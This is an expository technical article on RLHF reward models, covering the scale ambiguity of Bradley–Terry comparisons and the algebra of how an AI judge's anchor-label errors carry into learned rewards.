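# How an AI judge's errors enter a reward model when its labels set the scale

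## Why human comparisons leave the reward scale open

A reward model reads a question and an answer and returns one number, the reward, which should predict how much people would like the answer. Chatbot developers train reward models because people could not read every answer a language model writes during training. Reward models are part of a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe its usual steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers fine-tune a language model on example answers, collect human judgements of the answers it writes, and fit a reward model to those judgements. They then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher rewards, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour.

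Most of the human judgements are comparisons, in which a person sees a prompt (the user's question or instruction) and two answers to it, and picks the better one. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models, the user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the user to check a recent source. The rater prefers the second answer. People find it easier to choose between answers than to score them. Zhao (2026) remarks in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a rater may have no idea whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two is better.

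Though convenient, a comparison doesn't show how good either answer is. The Ramaphosa answer may have been excellent, or just less bad than the other one. Asking how much better the winner was doesn't settle this, and developers often discard the reply anyway. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes five-point and eight-point preference scales whose results early projects reduced to a plain choice before training. Some developers therefore fill the gap with absolute labels from another AI model, whose mistakes can then enter the reward. How much those mistakes can affect the reward depends on what the comparisons leave undetermined.

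### The Bradley–Terry model

Nearly all reward models of this kind rest on a formula older than computers. Zermelo introduced it in 1929 to estimate "playing strengths" from the results of games, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, according to the survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Each player has a positive strength, and the chance that one player beats another is the first player's strength divided by the sum of the two. In RLHF the answers are the players and the reward is the logarithm of the strength, which turns the formula into

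P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

r(A) is the reward of answer A, and σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 0.50. A gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. To train the reward model, developers usually attach a small output layer that returns a single number to a language model, then adjust both so that the formula assigns high probability to the choices raters made.

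One known limit of the formula is that it cannot represent a group of raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. But human comparisons would leave the reward scale open even if every rater behaved exactly as the formula predicts.

### The zero point is open for every prompt separately

If three answers to one prompt have rewards of 2, 1 and −1, the formula predicts that raters will choose the best over the middle one 73% of the time, the middle over the worst 88% of the time, and the best over the worst 95% of the time. Adding 10 to each reward gives 12, 11 and 9. The gaps are still 1, 2 and 3, so the percentages stay the same, as they would if we subtracted 50 from each reward. No number of comparisons, however careful the raters, could distinguish between these versions.

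Zhao proves that adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt leaves every comparison probability unchanged. Textbooks often state this only for a single constant added to every reward, which would be harmless because it preserves all differences between rewards. Write r(x, y) for the reward of answer y to prompt x, and let c(x) be any number that depends only on the prompt. Then r(x, y) and r(x, y) + c(x) give the same probabilities, because both answers in a comparison share the prompt and c(x) cancels in the subtraction. The zero point, meaning the level of quality that counts as a reward of zero, is therefore arbitrary for each prompt. A developer could raise every reward on cooking questions by 5, lower every reward on tax questions by 3, and fit the human data exactly as well as before.

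Statisticians face the same problem when they rank sports players. A global ranking requires a chain of matches linking every player to every other, so two leagues whose members never meet can be ranked separately but not together. Each prompt in preference data is like a separate league, because its answers are compared only with each other. Statisticians usually fix the level by making the scores sum to zero or by setting one chosen player's score to zero, and this works well within a league. But if a developer made the scores sum to zero for each prompt, a prompt with five excellent answers and a prompt with five useless ones would both have an average reward of zero, because the rule sets that average regardless of quality.

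A trained reward model returns a definite number for every answer, but the human choices it learned from don't determine the overall level of those numbers. Liu and colleagues show this in the simplest case, where the reward is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and answer. Training then uses only the difference between the features of the preferred answer and those of the rejected one, so any feature that depends on the prompt alone cancels out, and the data don't constrain its weight. The effect is harder to trace in a large neural network, where one set of weights serves all prompts, but the level is still a by-product of the network's design and training, not something that raters reported.

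One solution is to have people compare answers to different prompts, which would link the otherwise separate sets of answers. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends such comparisons, though for a different reason. Differences in quality tend to be larger across prompts, so raters order more pairs correctly. The standard datasets only compare answers to the same prompt.

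### The unit rests on an assumption about noise

A scale also needs a unit, the size of a step of one. The Bradley–Terry model appears to supply it, since a reward gap of 1 always means a 73% chance that the higher-reward answer wins. The unit comes from assuming that a rater's impression of an answer is its reward plus random noise, and that the rater picks whichever answer makes the stronger impression. If the noise has a standard Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve) with the same spread for every answer, the logistic formula follows. A step of one in reward therefore has a fixed size relative to the inconsistency of raters, and it multiplies the odds of winning by about 2.7.

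To compare reward gaps across prompts from choices alone, we have to assume that the noise has the same spread on every prompt. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) lets the spread vary with the prompt, so the probability of choosing A over B becomes σ((r(A) − r(B))/q), where q is the amount of noise on that prompt. A gap of 1 with q = 1 gives 73%, and so does a gap of 4 with q = 4. The first might be a small difference in quality on a clear question and the second a large difference on a vague one, but the record of choices would look the same because choices determine only the ratio of gap to noise.

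Two of the statisticians behind the Bradley–Terry survey take a further step in Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, where each answer has its own noise. Their model gives every answer an average reward r and a spread s, with bell-curve (Gaussian) noise, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the averages are 2 and 1 and the spreads 0.6 and 0.8. The fraction equals 1 and the probability is 84%. Multiply all four numbers by 5, to get averages of 10 and 5 and spreads of 3 and 4, and the fraction is still 1. Fang and colleagues prove that in general neither the level nor the scale of such a model follows from comparisons. When every comparison stays within one prompt, the same algebra allows a different shift and a different multiplier for each prompt.

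This extra freedom is worth accepting because raters disagree with one another. Suppose half of the raters love an answer and half dislike it, and they compare it with a bland one. The votes split evenly, so a model with fixed noise can only record a gap of zero, as it would for two answers that nobody can tell apart. Letting the spread of the noise vary keeps the two cases distinct, but it gives up the assumption that fixed the reward scale's unit.

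The economists Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) point out in *Time Will Tell* that without some assumption about noise, choices do not even establish which option a person values more. Suppose a rater finds A better than B by 1 on 60% of occasions and worse by 4 on the other 40%. The rater usually chooses A, yet on average values it less, by 1. The Bradley–Terry model rules out such cases by assuming that the noise in the difference between two answers is symmetric. Response times can supply part of the missing evidence, because people decide faster when the difference is large. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) used this pattern to build a training method that, in simulations, needed 61% to 83% of the data to match an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. But response times also vary with the rater's own speed and the complexity of the task, and at best they show how far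 apart two answers are, not whether both are good or both are terrible.

### Who needs absolute values

Shifting or stretching the reward scale doesn't change the order of answers to one prompt, so the open scale doesn't matter when the goal is only to pick the best one. It does matter when answers must meet a pass mark, which a Bradley–Terry model cannot set. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) sets one by adding an outside option, in effect "none of these", to the choices. Answers with a reward above that option's are acceptable, and those below it are not.

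Developers also need a common level to compare answers across prompts, for example when they select training data. *AIR* (2025) reports experiments in which pairs of answers with scores such as 9 and 7 made better training data than pairs with scores such as 3 and 1, although the margin was the same.

Rewards need a common unit before they can be added. If A beats B by 1 on helpfulness and loses by 0.6 on safety, A wins the sum. Doubling both the safety scores and their noise leaves every predicted choice about safety the same, but A now loses by 1.2 on safety, so B wins the sum. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) handles the same ambiguity in weighting several rewards by requiring the weights to sum to one. This fixes the overall size of the weights, but the scale of each reward has to come from elsewhere.

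### Anchor labels and the judge

The obvious remedy is to collect some anchor labels, which are absolute labels on single answers that a developer uses to fix the reward scale. An anchor label can be a score out of ten or a verdict of good, normal or bad. Fang and colleagues use the three-way verdict, which sets two thresholds, one between bad and normal answers and one between normal and good. Thermometer makers similarly use the freezing and boiling points of water. The first point fixes where one number goes on the glass, and the second fixes the size of a degree.

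People sometimes supply these labels, but most preference datasets contain little besides comparisons. Fang and colleagues therefore generate anchor labels automatically, using either an existing reward model or a large language model that scores each answer on several qualities. Both are judges, meaning models that label answers in place of a person. When human comparisons and judge labels both bear on the order of two answers, the comparisons can outweigh the labels. But the comparisons contain no information about a prompt's zero point, so they can't correct the judge's errors there.

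Two numbers describe how reliable a judge is when the label is simply good or bad. Sensitivity is the share of truly good answers that the judge calls good, and specificity is the share of truly bad answers that it calls bad. Both matter, since a judge that calls everything good has a perfect sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work through a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7. If θ is the true share of good answers, the judge on average calls good a share of

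(sensitivity + specificity − 1) × θ + (1 − specificity) = 0.6θ + 0.3.

This judge reports that 42% of answers are good when 20% are, and 84% when 90% are. Its two kinds of mistake cancel only when 75% are good. Because it overstates the share of good answers in weak sets and understates it in strong ones, subtracting a fixed amount can't correct both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises researchers to publish a judge's sensitivity and specificity next to its scores. Labeling answers good, normal or bad involves two thresholds, and a judge may be reliable at one and poor at the other, so each threshold needs its own sensitivity and specificity.

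From here on, "truly good" means that human raters would call the answer good. Lee and colleagues use the same standard, provided that raters either agree or settle their disagreements by a rule fixed in advance. The assumption that raters are right is convenient but not quite true, because they get tired and misread instructions, and Lambert lists a preference for long answers and flattery among the biases in the data they produce. Under this standard, a judge that shares the raters' preference for padded answers is not making an error.

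## How published reward models use machine labels to set the scale

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), an early design, trained a model to predict how harmful an answer is and used absolute labels from paid crowdworkers to set the point where harm begins. Later designs work in much the same way but get these labels from an AI judge, so *Safe RLHF* is a useful example of what the labels do.

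### A label that marks zero

The model's output is a cost, and a higher cost means a more harmful answer. Crowdworkers labelled each answer safe or unsafe, calling it safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They also ranked answers to the same prompt by harmlessness. For each pair, training minimises

−log σ(C(w) − C(l)) − log σ(s(w) × C(w)) − log σ(s(l) × C(l)),

where C is the cost, w is the more harmful answer, l is the less harmful one, and s is +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe.

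The first term is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Each of the other two works like an extra comparison with an imaginary answer whose cost is zero. An unsafe answer should score as more harmful than the imaginary one, and a safe answer as less harmful. The same imaginary answer is used for every prompt, so it gives a common zero point to prompts that ordinary comparisons leave separate. The assumption about noise still sets the unit, so a cost of 1 means a 73% chance that a crowdworker labels the answer unsafe.

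Dai and colleagues needed the zero point for the next step, in which they trained a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost below a limit. Moving the zero point also moves the limit. After three rounds, the share of test answers that crowdworkers labelled harmful had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%. Using a plain safety classifier instead of the cost model improved harmlessness much less, so the comparisons evidently added something to the labels. The experiments did not include deliberately wrong labels, but the real labels were noisy, with crowdworkers agreeing with one another on safety only 66.53% of the time.

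Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) object in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the comparisons outweigh the labels. Five answers to a prompt supply five labels but ten comparisons, and the imbalance grows with each additional answer. In their example, a very safe answer has a cost of −0.9, and raters consistently find a second safe answer slightly more harmful. The comparisons push the second answer's cost up, while its label pushes it down. With two comparisons for every label, the best-fitting cost for the second answer is about 0.1, which counts as unsafe because it is above zero.

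That arithmetic is right for the loss in the example, but Safe RLHF uses a different loss. It includes both label terms in every pair, so the comparisons can never outnumber them. The best-fitting cost for the second answer is then −0.45, halfway between −0.9 and zero, and adding more comparisons doesn't change it. A second example, meant to show that the loss heavily penalises correct costs, puts the safe answer where Dai and colleagues put the more harmful one. With the answers in the right order, the loss is about 0.44 rather than 12.2.

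A zero point learned from people's labels on one set of answers can be badly off on another. Pandit and colleagues ran the Safe RLHF cost model on 1,000 answers written by the Safe RLHF language model. It classified 94 as safe, but human experts confirmed that at least 714 were. One harmless reply, which advised a novelist's character to call a locksmith, got a cost of 0.80. On its own held-out data, the same kind of cost model had agreed with the crowdworkers' labels 85% to 96% of the time. Pandit and colleagues think that the cost model reacts to alarming words, and their examples fit that. Their explanation is less certain than the result, because the new prompts included many attempts to trick a model into giving harmful answers, and the experts may have judged safety by a different standard from the crowdworkers.

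### Three levels on a nine-point scale

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, use three levels of quality where Safe RLHF has two of safety, and their labels come mainly from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. Their reward model rates answers from 1 to 9, but it returns a probability for each of the nine ratings instead of settling on one. The chance that the chosen answer beats the rejected one is the chance that a rating drawn from the first distribution is higher than a rating drawn from the second:

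P = Σₛ p_chosen(s) × [total probability that p_rejected gives to ratings below s].

Training minimises −log P, where P is the probability that the chosen answer scores higher than the rejected one. Suppose the chosen answer has a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 6, while the rejected answer is equally likely to get a 7 or a 3. An 8 always wins, and a 6 wins only against a 3, which is half the time, so P = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

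This loss depends only on which rating is higher, so on the nine-point scale, ratings of 8 and 6 fit a comparison exactly as well as ratings of 4 and 2. To distinguish these cases, Chen and colleagues label each answer and assign ratings 1–3 to bad answers, 4–6 to normal ones and 7–9 to good ones. P then counts only ratings in the labelled ranges. If the chosen answer in the example is labelled good and the rejected answer bad, only the chosen answer's 8 and the rejected answer's 3 count, so P falls to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and the loss rises from 0.22 to 1.20. To reduce the loss, training has to shift probability from 6 into the good range for the chosen answer and from 7 into the bad range for the rejected one.

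In this version, when the two labels differ, a 7 and a 9 count equally for a good answer, so training does not push the rating higher. Chen and colleagues therefore enlarge the block of permitted rating pairs into a triangle so that training favors the higher rating, a method they call region flooding. Removing the enlargement lowered performance by 1.0% to 2.9% on a benchmark of correct and incorrect answers.

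With two boundaries, the labels fix both the zero point and the unit, and GPT-4o supplies most of the information about where those boundaries lie. It scored each answer on qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness, and Chen and colleagues converted the average score into a level. They then corrected some labels by hand. For maths and coding, where they could check the answer, they downgraded wrong answers to bad. The correction only lowered levels, so a right answer that GPT-4o had marked too low kept its low level.

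They also discarded pairs whose levels contradicted the preference, such as a normal answer chosen over a good one, and found that these made up less than 0.1% of the data. This low rate is weak evidence that GPT-4o's levels are accurate. Part of the training data comes from UltraFeedback, whose preferences rest on scores from GPT-4. And the check can detect only errors that put two answers in the wrong order. If GPT-4o rated both answers to a prompt one level too high, the pair would pass.

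The labels had a mixed effect on accuracy. Chen and colleagues trained reward models of four sizes, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, with and without the levels, and tested them on four benchmarks in which the reward model has to pick the better answer to a prompt. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning, RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness, and the two PPE benchmarks cover human preferences and verifiable correctness. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the levels were added.

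| Parameters | RewardBench | RewardBench, reasoning only | RMB | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | −1.6 | −5.7 | −1.4 | +1.2 | +1.1 |
| 14 billion | −2.0 | −11.6 | −1.0 | +0.4 | +1.3 |
| 32 billion | −2.4 | −8.3 | −0.8 | +0.7 | +1.2 |
| 72 billion | −0.2 | −5.9 | +0.7 | +0.2 | +2.1 |

Chen and colleagues suspect that the judge's labels caused the losses. They think the hand-corrected labels work well where answers are verifiably right or wrong but add noise elsewhere. The results by section don't fit this explanation very well. The fall on RewardBench comes almost entirely from its reasoning section, which consists of maths and coding problems, the kinds whose labels people had checked. On the chat and safety sections, the models with levels did about as well as the others, or slightly better.

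Their other evidence comes from an experiment in which six experts assigned levels to 31,000 role-playing dialogues, and a label counted only if at least two experts agreed. Adding these levels raised the overall score from 64.3 to 65.4, or from 68.1 to 70.2 when the training data also included unlabelled general comparisons. The gains are consistent with human labels being better, but the subject matter changed along with the labeller. A clean test would compare human and machine labels on the same answers.

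Some checks do concern absolute quality. Experts picked 100 clearly good and 100 clearly bad answers, and the 32-billion-parameter model trained with levels rated most of the first group 7–9 and most of the second 1–3. The model can therefore separate the extremes, but this test gives little evidence about answers near a boundary between levels, where an overly generous judge would cause the most errors. Chen and colleagues also measured calibration, meaning how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The average mismatch was 10.62% without the levels and 5.18% with them. However, GPT-4o helped verify the correct levels for this test, so any bias it introduced into the training labels could also have affected the test labels.

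The remaining ablations concern the method more than the labels. Replacing the loss with Bradley–Terry lowered performance by 1.1% to 2.1%. Reporting the most likely rating instead of the average lowered it by 8.7% to 17.5%, mostly because it produced ties. An ordinary three-way classifier trained on the same labels scored 70.6 overall at best, compared with 73.9. Moving the boundaries to 0–3, 4–5 and 6–9 barely changed the score (73.8), which makes sense because it renames the ratings without changing any answer's label.

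### Two thresholds and a noise level

Fang and colleagues need absolute labels for a further reason: comparisons leave open the common scale of an answer's average reward r and its spread s, the measure of disagreement among raters. Their three-way verdict closes the gap because it answers two yes-or-no questions: whether the answer clears the lower threshold τ₁, and whether it clears the higher one, τ₂. The chance of clearing threshold τ is Φ((r − τ)/s), so the two chances give two equations in two unknowns. Write z₁ and z₂ for the values at which Φ equals those chances. Then

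s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s × z₁.

If the thresholds are −1 and 1, an answer with an 84% chance of clearing the lower one and a 50% chance of clearing the upper one has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, which gives a spread of s = 2 and an average reward of r = 1. A second answer with the same chance of clearing the upper threshold but a 98% chance of clearing the lower one has the same average reward, but its z₁ is about 2, so its spread is only about 1. The first answer is labeled bad 16% of the time and the second 2% of the time, and this difference lets the model estimate disagreement separately from quality. A judge reluctant to label answers bad would therefore make raters seem more unanimous than they are.

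The thresholds need to be some distance apart and not too extreme. If they nearly coincide, the second question adds little to the first. If almost every answer clears them, or almost none does, the labels carry little information.

Training adds two losses together. The first uses the share of raters who preferred each answer, so a three-to-two vote counts as 60% rather than as a win. The second is the negative log-probability of the three-way label, multiplied by 0.1 in the main experiments. Fang and colleagues prove that the estimates of r and s approach their true values as both datasets grow, at a speed that depends on the smaller of the two, so adding comparisons can't make up for having few anchor labels. The proof assumes that the labels come from the same underlying opinions as the comparisons. If a judge's standards differ from the raters', collecting more labels would just make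 the scale match the judge's standards more closely.

In practice the verdicts come from a continuous score. The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 outputs this score directly, while the language model DeepSeek-V4, in its Pro or Flash version, marks each answer from 1 to 10 on six qualities. The marks are then weighted: 25% each for instruction-following and factual correctness, 20% for completeness, and 10% each for clarity, conciseness and safety. Fang and colleagues subtract the average score over the training set and put the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles. A quarter of the answers are therefore labelled bad and a quarter good, however strong or weak the set is. The thresholds stay on the judge's own scale, so the reward is in the judge's units, either Skywork's or points out of ten.

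The spread of the labels also differs from the theory, in which an answer's labels vary because people disagree about it. Here a given judge labels each answer only once, so the training data can only show how labels vary across answers that the reward model represents similarly. That variation may not resemble human disagreement, and the remaining information about disagreement has to come from the votes in the comparisons.

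The anchors helped most on RewardBench. Fang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on MultiPref, a set of about 8,000 comparisons with several raters each. On RewardBench, a Bradley–Terry reward model picked the better answer 72.6% of the time, the model with a spread but no anchors 78.3%, and the versions with anchors 80.7% to 83.1%. The gain was smaller when they trained on HelpSteer2, a similar dataset, where Bradley–Terry reached 87.1% and the anchored versions 87.6% to 88.8%. For models trained on MultiPref, accuracy on PPE Preference rose only from 60.4% to between 60.5% and 61.3%. The anchors also weakened a strong correlation between r and s in the unanchored model, which suggests that they helped separate quality from disagreement.

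None of this shows that the anchors put the scale in the right place. Picking the better of two answers depends only on their order, and the anchor labels contain information about order whenever two answers to a prompt get different labels. Skywork's model scores 93.1% on RewardBench, so some of the gain may come from the new model learning Skywork's rankings. This can't explain all of the gain, because one smaller model trained with the DeepSeek Flash judge's anchors reached 83.8%, although the judge itself scores only 81.7%.

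Fang and colleagues also used their reward models to choose among up to 64 answers to a prompt and to train a language model. The anchored versions beat the alternatives in both tasks. Another reward model, UltraRM-13b, scored the results, so a bias shared by the models would look like an improvement. In one finding that uses the spread, ranking answers by a cautious estimate, which subtracts a multiple of s from r, selected better answers than ranking by more optimistic estimates.

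The anchored models still beat nearly all the others when half the anchor labels were removed. Fang and colleagues ran the only direct test of bad labels in any of these designs. In a simulation with 10,000 artificial training examples, they replaced up to 40% of the anchor labels with one of the other two levels, chosen at random. Accuracy declined gradually but stayed above that of the model without anchors.

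Random replacement is a milder test than a real judge's errors would be, because it treats cooking and tax questions alike, and long and short answers alike, whereas a real judge may be generous to one kind and harsh to another. The measures used would also fail to detect much of the damage, because accuracy, the quality of the predicted preference probabilities and the correlation with the true reward all stay the same if every reward rises by 5, or if every reward and spread doubles. Testing whether bad labels move the scale would require comparing the rewards themselves with the true values.

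### Grades that weight the loss

Another use of machine labels leaves the zero point alone. For its reward model INF-ORM, the AI company INF (2024) took some 80,000 existing comparisons and had GPT-4o grade how much better the chosen answer was: slightly better, better or much better. The grades became weights in the Bradley–Terry loss,

−d × log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

times a constant. INF first set d to 1, 2 and 3, then changed the values to 1, 3 and 10 and found that the results improved, though its account gives no figures for that change alone. The finished model, an average of two training runs, topped the RewardBench ranking in December 2024 with 95.1%. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at Nvidia had used the same kind of weighting in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), but there people graded the strength of their own preferences.

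It would be easy to assume that such weights only make training pay more attention to clear cases. They can also change the reward that training is aiming for. Take a large group of similar comparisons between A and B, in which A wins with probability p. Let m₁ be the average weight when A wins, m₂ the average weight when B wins, and g the reward gap r(A) − r(B). The average loss is

−p × m₁ × log σ(g) − (1 − p) × m₂ × log(1 − σ(g)).

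At the minimum the slope is zero, which requires p × m₁ × (1 − σ(g)) = (1 − p) × m₂ × σ(g). Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

g = logit p + ln(m₁/m₂),

where logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)) is the gap that an unweighted loss would produce. If the weights are equal, the second term vanishes, so a grade of 10 for both outcomes has the same target as a grade of 1 for both. Weights of 10 and 1 add 2.30 to the gap. If raters prefer A 60% of the time, the correct gap is 0.41, but the weighted loss produces 2.71, which corresponds to a 94% preference. INF's change of values therefore raised the largest possible addition from ln 3, or 1.10, to 2.30 without altering a single grade.

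Whether the extra term is a fault depends on how accurate the grades are. The rater described earlier prefers A by 1 on 60% of occasions and B by 4 on the rest. Weights of 1 and 4 change the gap from 0.41 to −0.98, which puts B ahead, in line with the rater's average valuation. Accurate grades can therefore recover some of the information about strength of preference that is missing from choices alone. In the role-playing experiment of Chen and colleagues, weights of 1, 3 and 10 based on the experts' levels raised a Bradley–Terry model's overall score from 63.5 to 64.2, and from 66.3 to 67.9 with the extra general data.

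Suppose GPT-4o is more biased toward long answers than people are, and labels the winner "much better" whenever it is the longer answer and "slightly better" whenever it is the shorter one. The reward model then adds 2.30 to the advantage of every long answer, although the people who made the choices showed no such preference. The human choices still affect the reward through logit p, but they don't cancel this addition. The loss contains only differences between answers to the same prompt, so even wrong grades cannot shift a prompt's zero point. INF did not test the effect of poor grades.

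### The missing measurement

The formulas show where a judge's label enters each reward, but not how large the label's error is. To measure that error, people would have to label a sample of the answers the judge labelled. A developer could then work out the judge's sensitivity and specificity at each threshold, or see how its grades differ from people's for each kind of answer. Chen and colleagues checked GPT-4o's levels against known solutions in maths and coding but give no error rates. Fang and colleagues report only how well their judges order pairs, and a judge can order every pair correctly while still placing all the answers to a prompt one level too high.

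## What theory says about how a judge's error reaches the reward

A judge might score every answer to a prompt one point too high, or it might add the point only to the longer answer. Human comparisons partly correct the second error but contain no information about the first. We can use simple algebra to work out how much of each error ends up in the reward and which uses of the reward it harms.

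### Splitting the error

For each answer to a prompt, let h be the score people would give it and a the score the judge gives it. The judge's error is e = a − h. The prompt-level error b is the average of e over the prompt's answers. The within-prompt error for each answer is e − b, which averages zero over those answers.

Suppose people would score two answers 3 and 1, and the judge scores them 5 and 2. The errors are 2 and 1, so the prompt-level error is 1.5 and the within-prompt errors are +0.5 and −0.5. The judge puts the gap between the answers at 3 instead of 2, and that error of 1 comes entirely from the within-prompt errors.

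An overall measure of agreement mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, separated the two for 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Scores from the judge, OpenAI's GPT-5, had a correlation of 0.47 with a set of reference scores, but only 0.27 once Landesberg removed each prompt's average. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores, so the overall correlation mostly reflected agreement about which prompts had good answers.

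A shared error is also hard to spot from the judge's scores alone. In *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) simulate scores for how specific students' goals are, on a scale from 0 to 2. Raising every score by one leaves the estimated effect of specificity on performance unchanged at 0.49. Some scores then reach 3, which looks suspicious, but a researcher without the true labels couldn't tell whether a score of 1 was correct or should have been 0.

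### Squared losses on a pair of answers

The simplest model of an anchored reward has two answers to one prompt, with rewards r₁ and r₂. Assume that the human comparisons have established the correct gap, h₁ − h₂, and that training minimises

A(r₁ − a₁)² + A(r₂ − a₂)² + H[(r₁ − r₂) − (h₁ − h₂)]²,

where A is the weight on each anchor label and H is the weight on the comparison.

It helps to rewrite this in terms of the average reward m and the gap d = r₁ − r₂. Let m_J and d_J be the judge's average and gap, and d_h the human gap. The loss becomes

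2A(m − m_J)² + (A/2)(d − d_J)² + H(d − d_h)².

The average reward appears only in the first term, which is smallest when m = m_J. The average reward therefore equals the judge's average, and the prompt-level error passes into it whole. The gap appears in two terms, one pulling it toward the judge's gap and the other toward the human gap. Setting the slope to zero gives A(d − d_J) + 2H(d − d_h) = 0, and so

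d = d_h + [A/(A + 2H)] × (d_J − d_h).

A share A/(A + 2H) of the judge's error in the gap remains, which is 20% when A = 1 and H = 2. In the example, people would have given the two answers 3 and 1, but the rewards are 4.6 and 2.4. The gap is therefore 2.2 instead of 2, and the average is 3.5 instead of 2. The comparisons have removed most of the error in the gap, but both rewards are still about 1.5 too high.

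More human comparisons reduce the judge's error in the gap between answers, but the prompt-level error still reaches the reward in full. If a prompt has n answers and people compare every pair, the same calculation gives A/(A + nH) as the share of the gap error that survives, or 11% for four answers with the same weights.

Lowering the anchor weight has the same limitation. With A = 0.1 and H = 1, less than 5% of the error in the gap remains, but the average reward still equals the judge's average, as it does for any A above zero, because nothing else in the loss constrains the average. A small weight, such as the 0.1 that Fang, Han and colleagues put on their anchor labels, can therefore protect the order of the answers but not the zero point.

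Labelling only one answer per prompt makes the zero point depend on a single label. If only the first answer in the example is labelled, training can fit both the label and the correct gap of 2 exactly, giving r₁ = 5 and r₂ = 3. The first label's full error of 2 then shifts both rewards. A second label would have averaged the two errors.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) derive the same split in *Poolwise* for a reward model trained directly on ratings. The squared error for a prompt's answers equals a within-prompt term plus the squared difference between their average reward and average rating. They use human ratings, but the algebra doesn't depend on who supplies the ratings.

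### Where real training departs from the model

The derivation assumes that training can set the rewards for each prompt independently. A neural network uses the same weights for all prompts, so it can't fit every prompt's error separately. If a judge is too generous on one cooking question and too harsh on a very similar one, the errors tend to average out. But the network can learn an error that follows a recognisable pattern, such as generosity toward all cooking questions, and repeat it on new prompts. The claim that prompt-level error passes fully into the reward is therefore most accurate for systematic errors, which more data won't remove.

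The squared loss also gives every comparison the same pull, whereas the pull of the Bradley–Terry loss depends on how lopsided the pair is. Near the correct gap, the curvature of the Bradley–Terry loss for one comparison is P(1 − P), where P is the chance that the better answer wins. That is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair and only 0.045 for a pair with a gap of 3. With the same number of comparisons and the same squared anchor loss, if 20% of a small error in the gap remains for the even pair, about 58% remains for the lopsided one. A judge's exaggeration of large differences is thus harder to correct than its mistakes about closely matched answers, though it is less likely to reverse the order of the answers.

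### Yes/no labels

Many anchor labels are verdicts. Take a group of answers that the reward model represents alike, and let θ be the probability that people would call one of them good. Write q₁ for the judge's sensitivity and q₀ for its specificity. The judge calls an answer from the group good with probability

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

This is the earlier formula for the share of answers a judge calls good, rearranged. A reward model trained on these verdicts with the usual logistic loss learns the log-odds of p, ln(p/(1 − p)), when it should learn the log-odds of θ. The table shows the results for a lenient judge with sensitivity 0.95 and specificity 0.70.

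| People call it good | Judge calls it good | Correct log-odds | Log-odds learned from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43% | −1.39 | −0.28 |
| 50% | 62.5% | 0 | 0.51 |
| 80% | 82% | 1.39 | 1.52 |

All three rewards are too high, by 1.10, 0.51 and 0.13, and the gap between the first and the last shrinks from 2.77 to 1.80. Because the judge passes 30% of bad answers, even an answer that nobody likes gets learned log-odds of −0.85, the lowest reward that can be learned from the verdicts alone.

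The compression is strongest among weak answers. A small change in the correct log-odds changes the learned log-odds by J × θ(1 − θ)/[p(1 − p)] times as much, where J = q₁ + q₀ − 1 is 0.65 for this judge. This factor is 0.69 at θ = 50% and 0.14 at θ = 5%, so a poor answer and a much worse one end up with similar learned log-odds. The factor is below 1 for every judge that does better than chance but makes mistakes.

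If a developer accepts answers with at least a 50% chance of being good, the pass mark is a reward of zero. To find out what this admits, we can solve the formula for θ. Lee and colleagues use the resulting expression, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, to correct judges' scores:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Setting p = 0.5 gives 0.2/0.65, or 31%. The developer would be accepting answers that people would accept only 31% of the time. With a strict judge whose two rates are swapped, the developer would reject any answer that people would accept less than 69% of the time.

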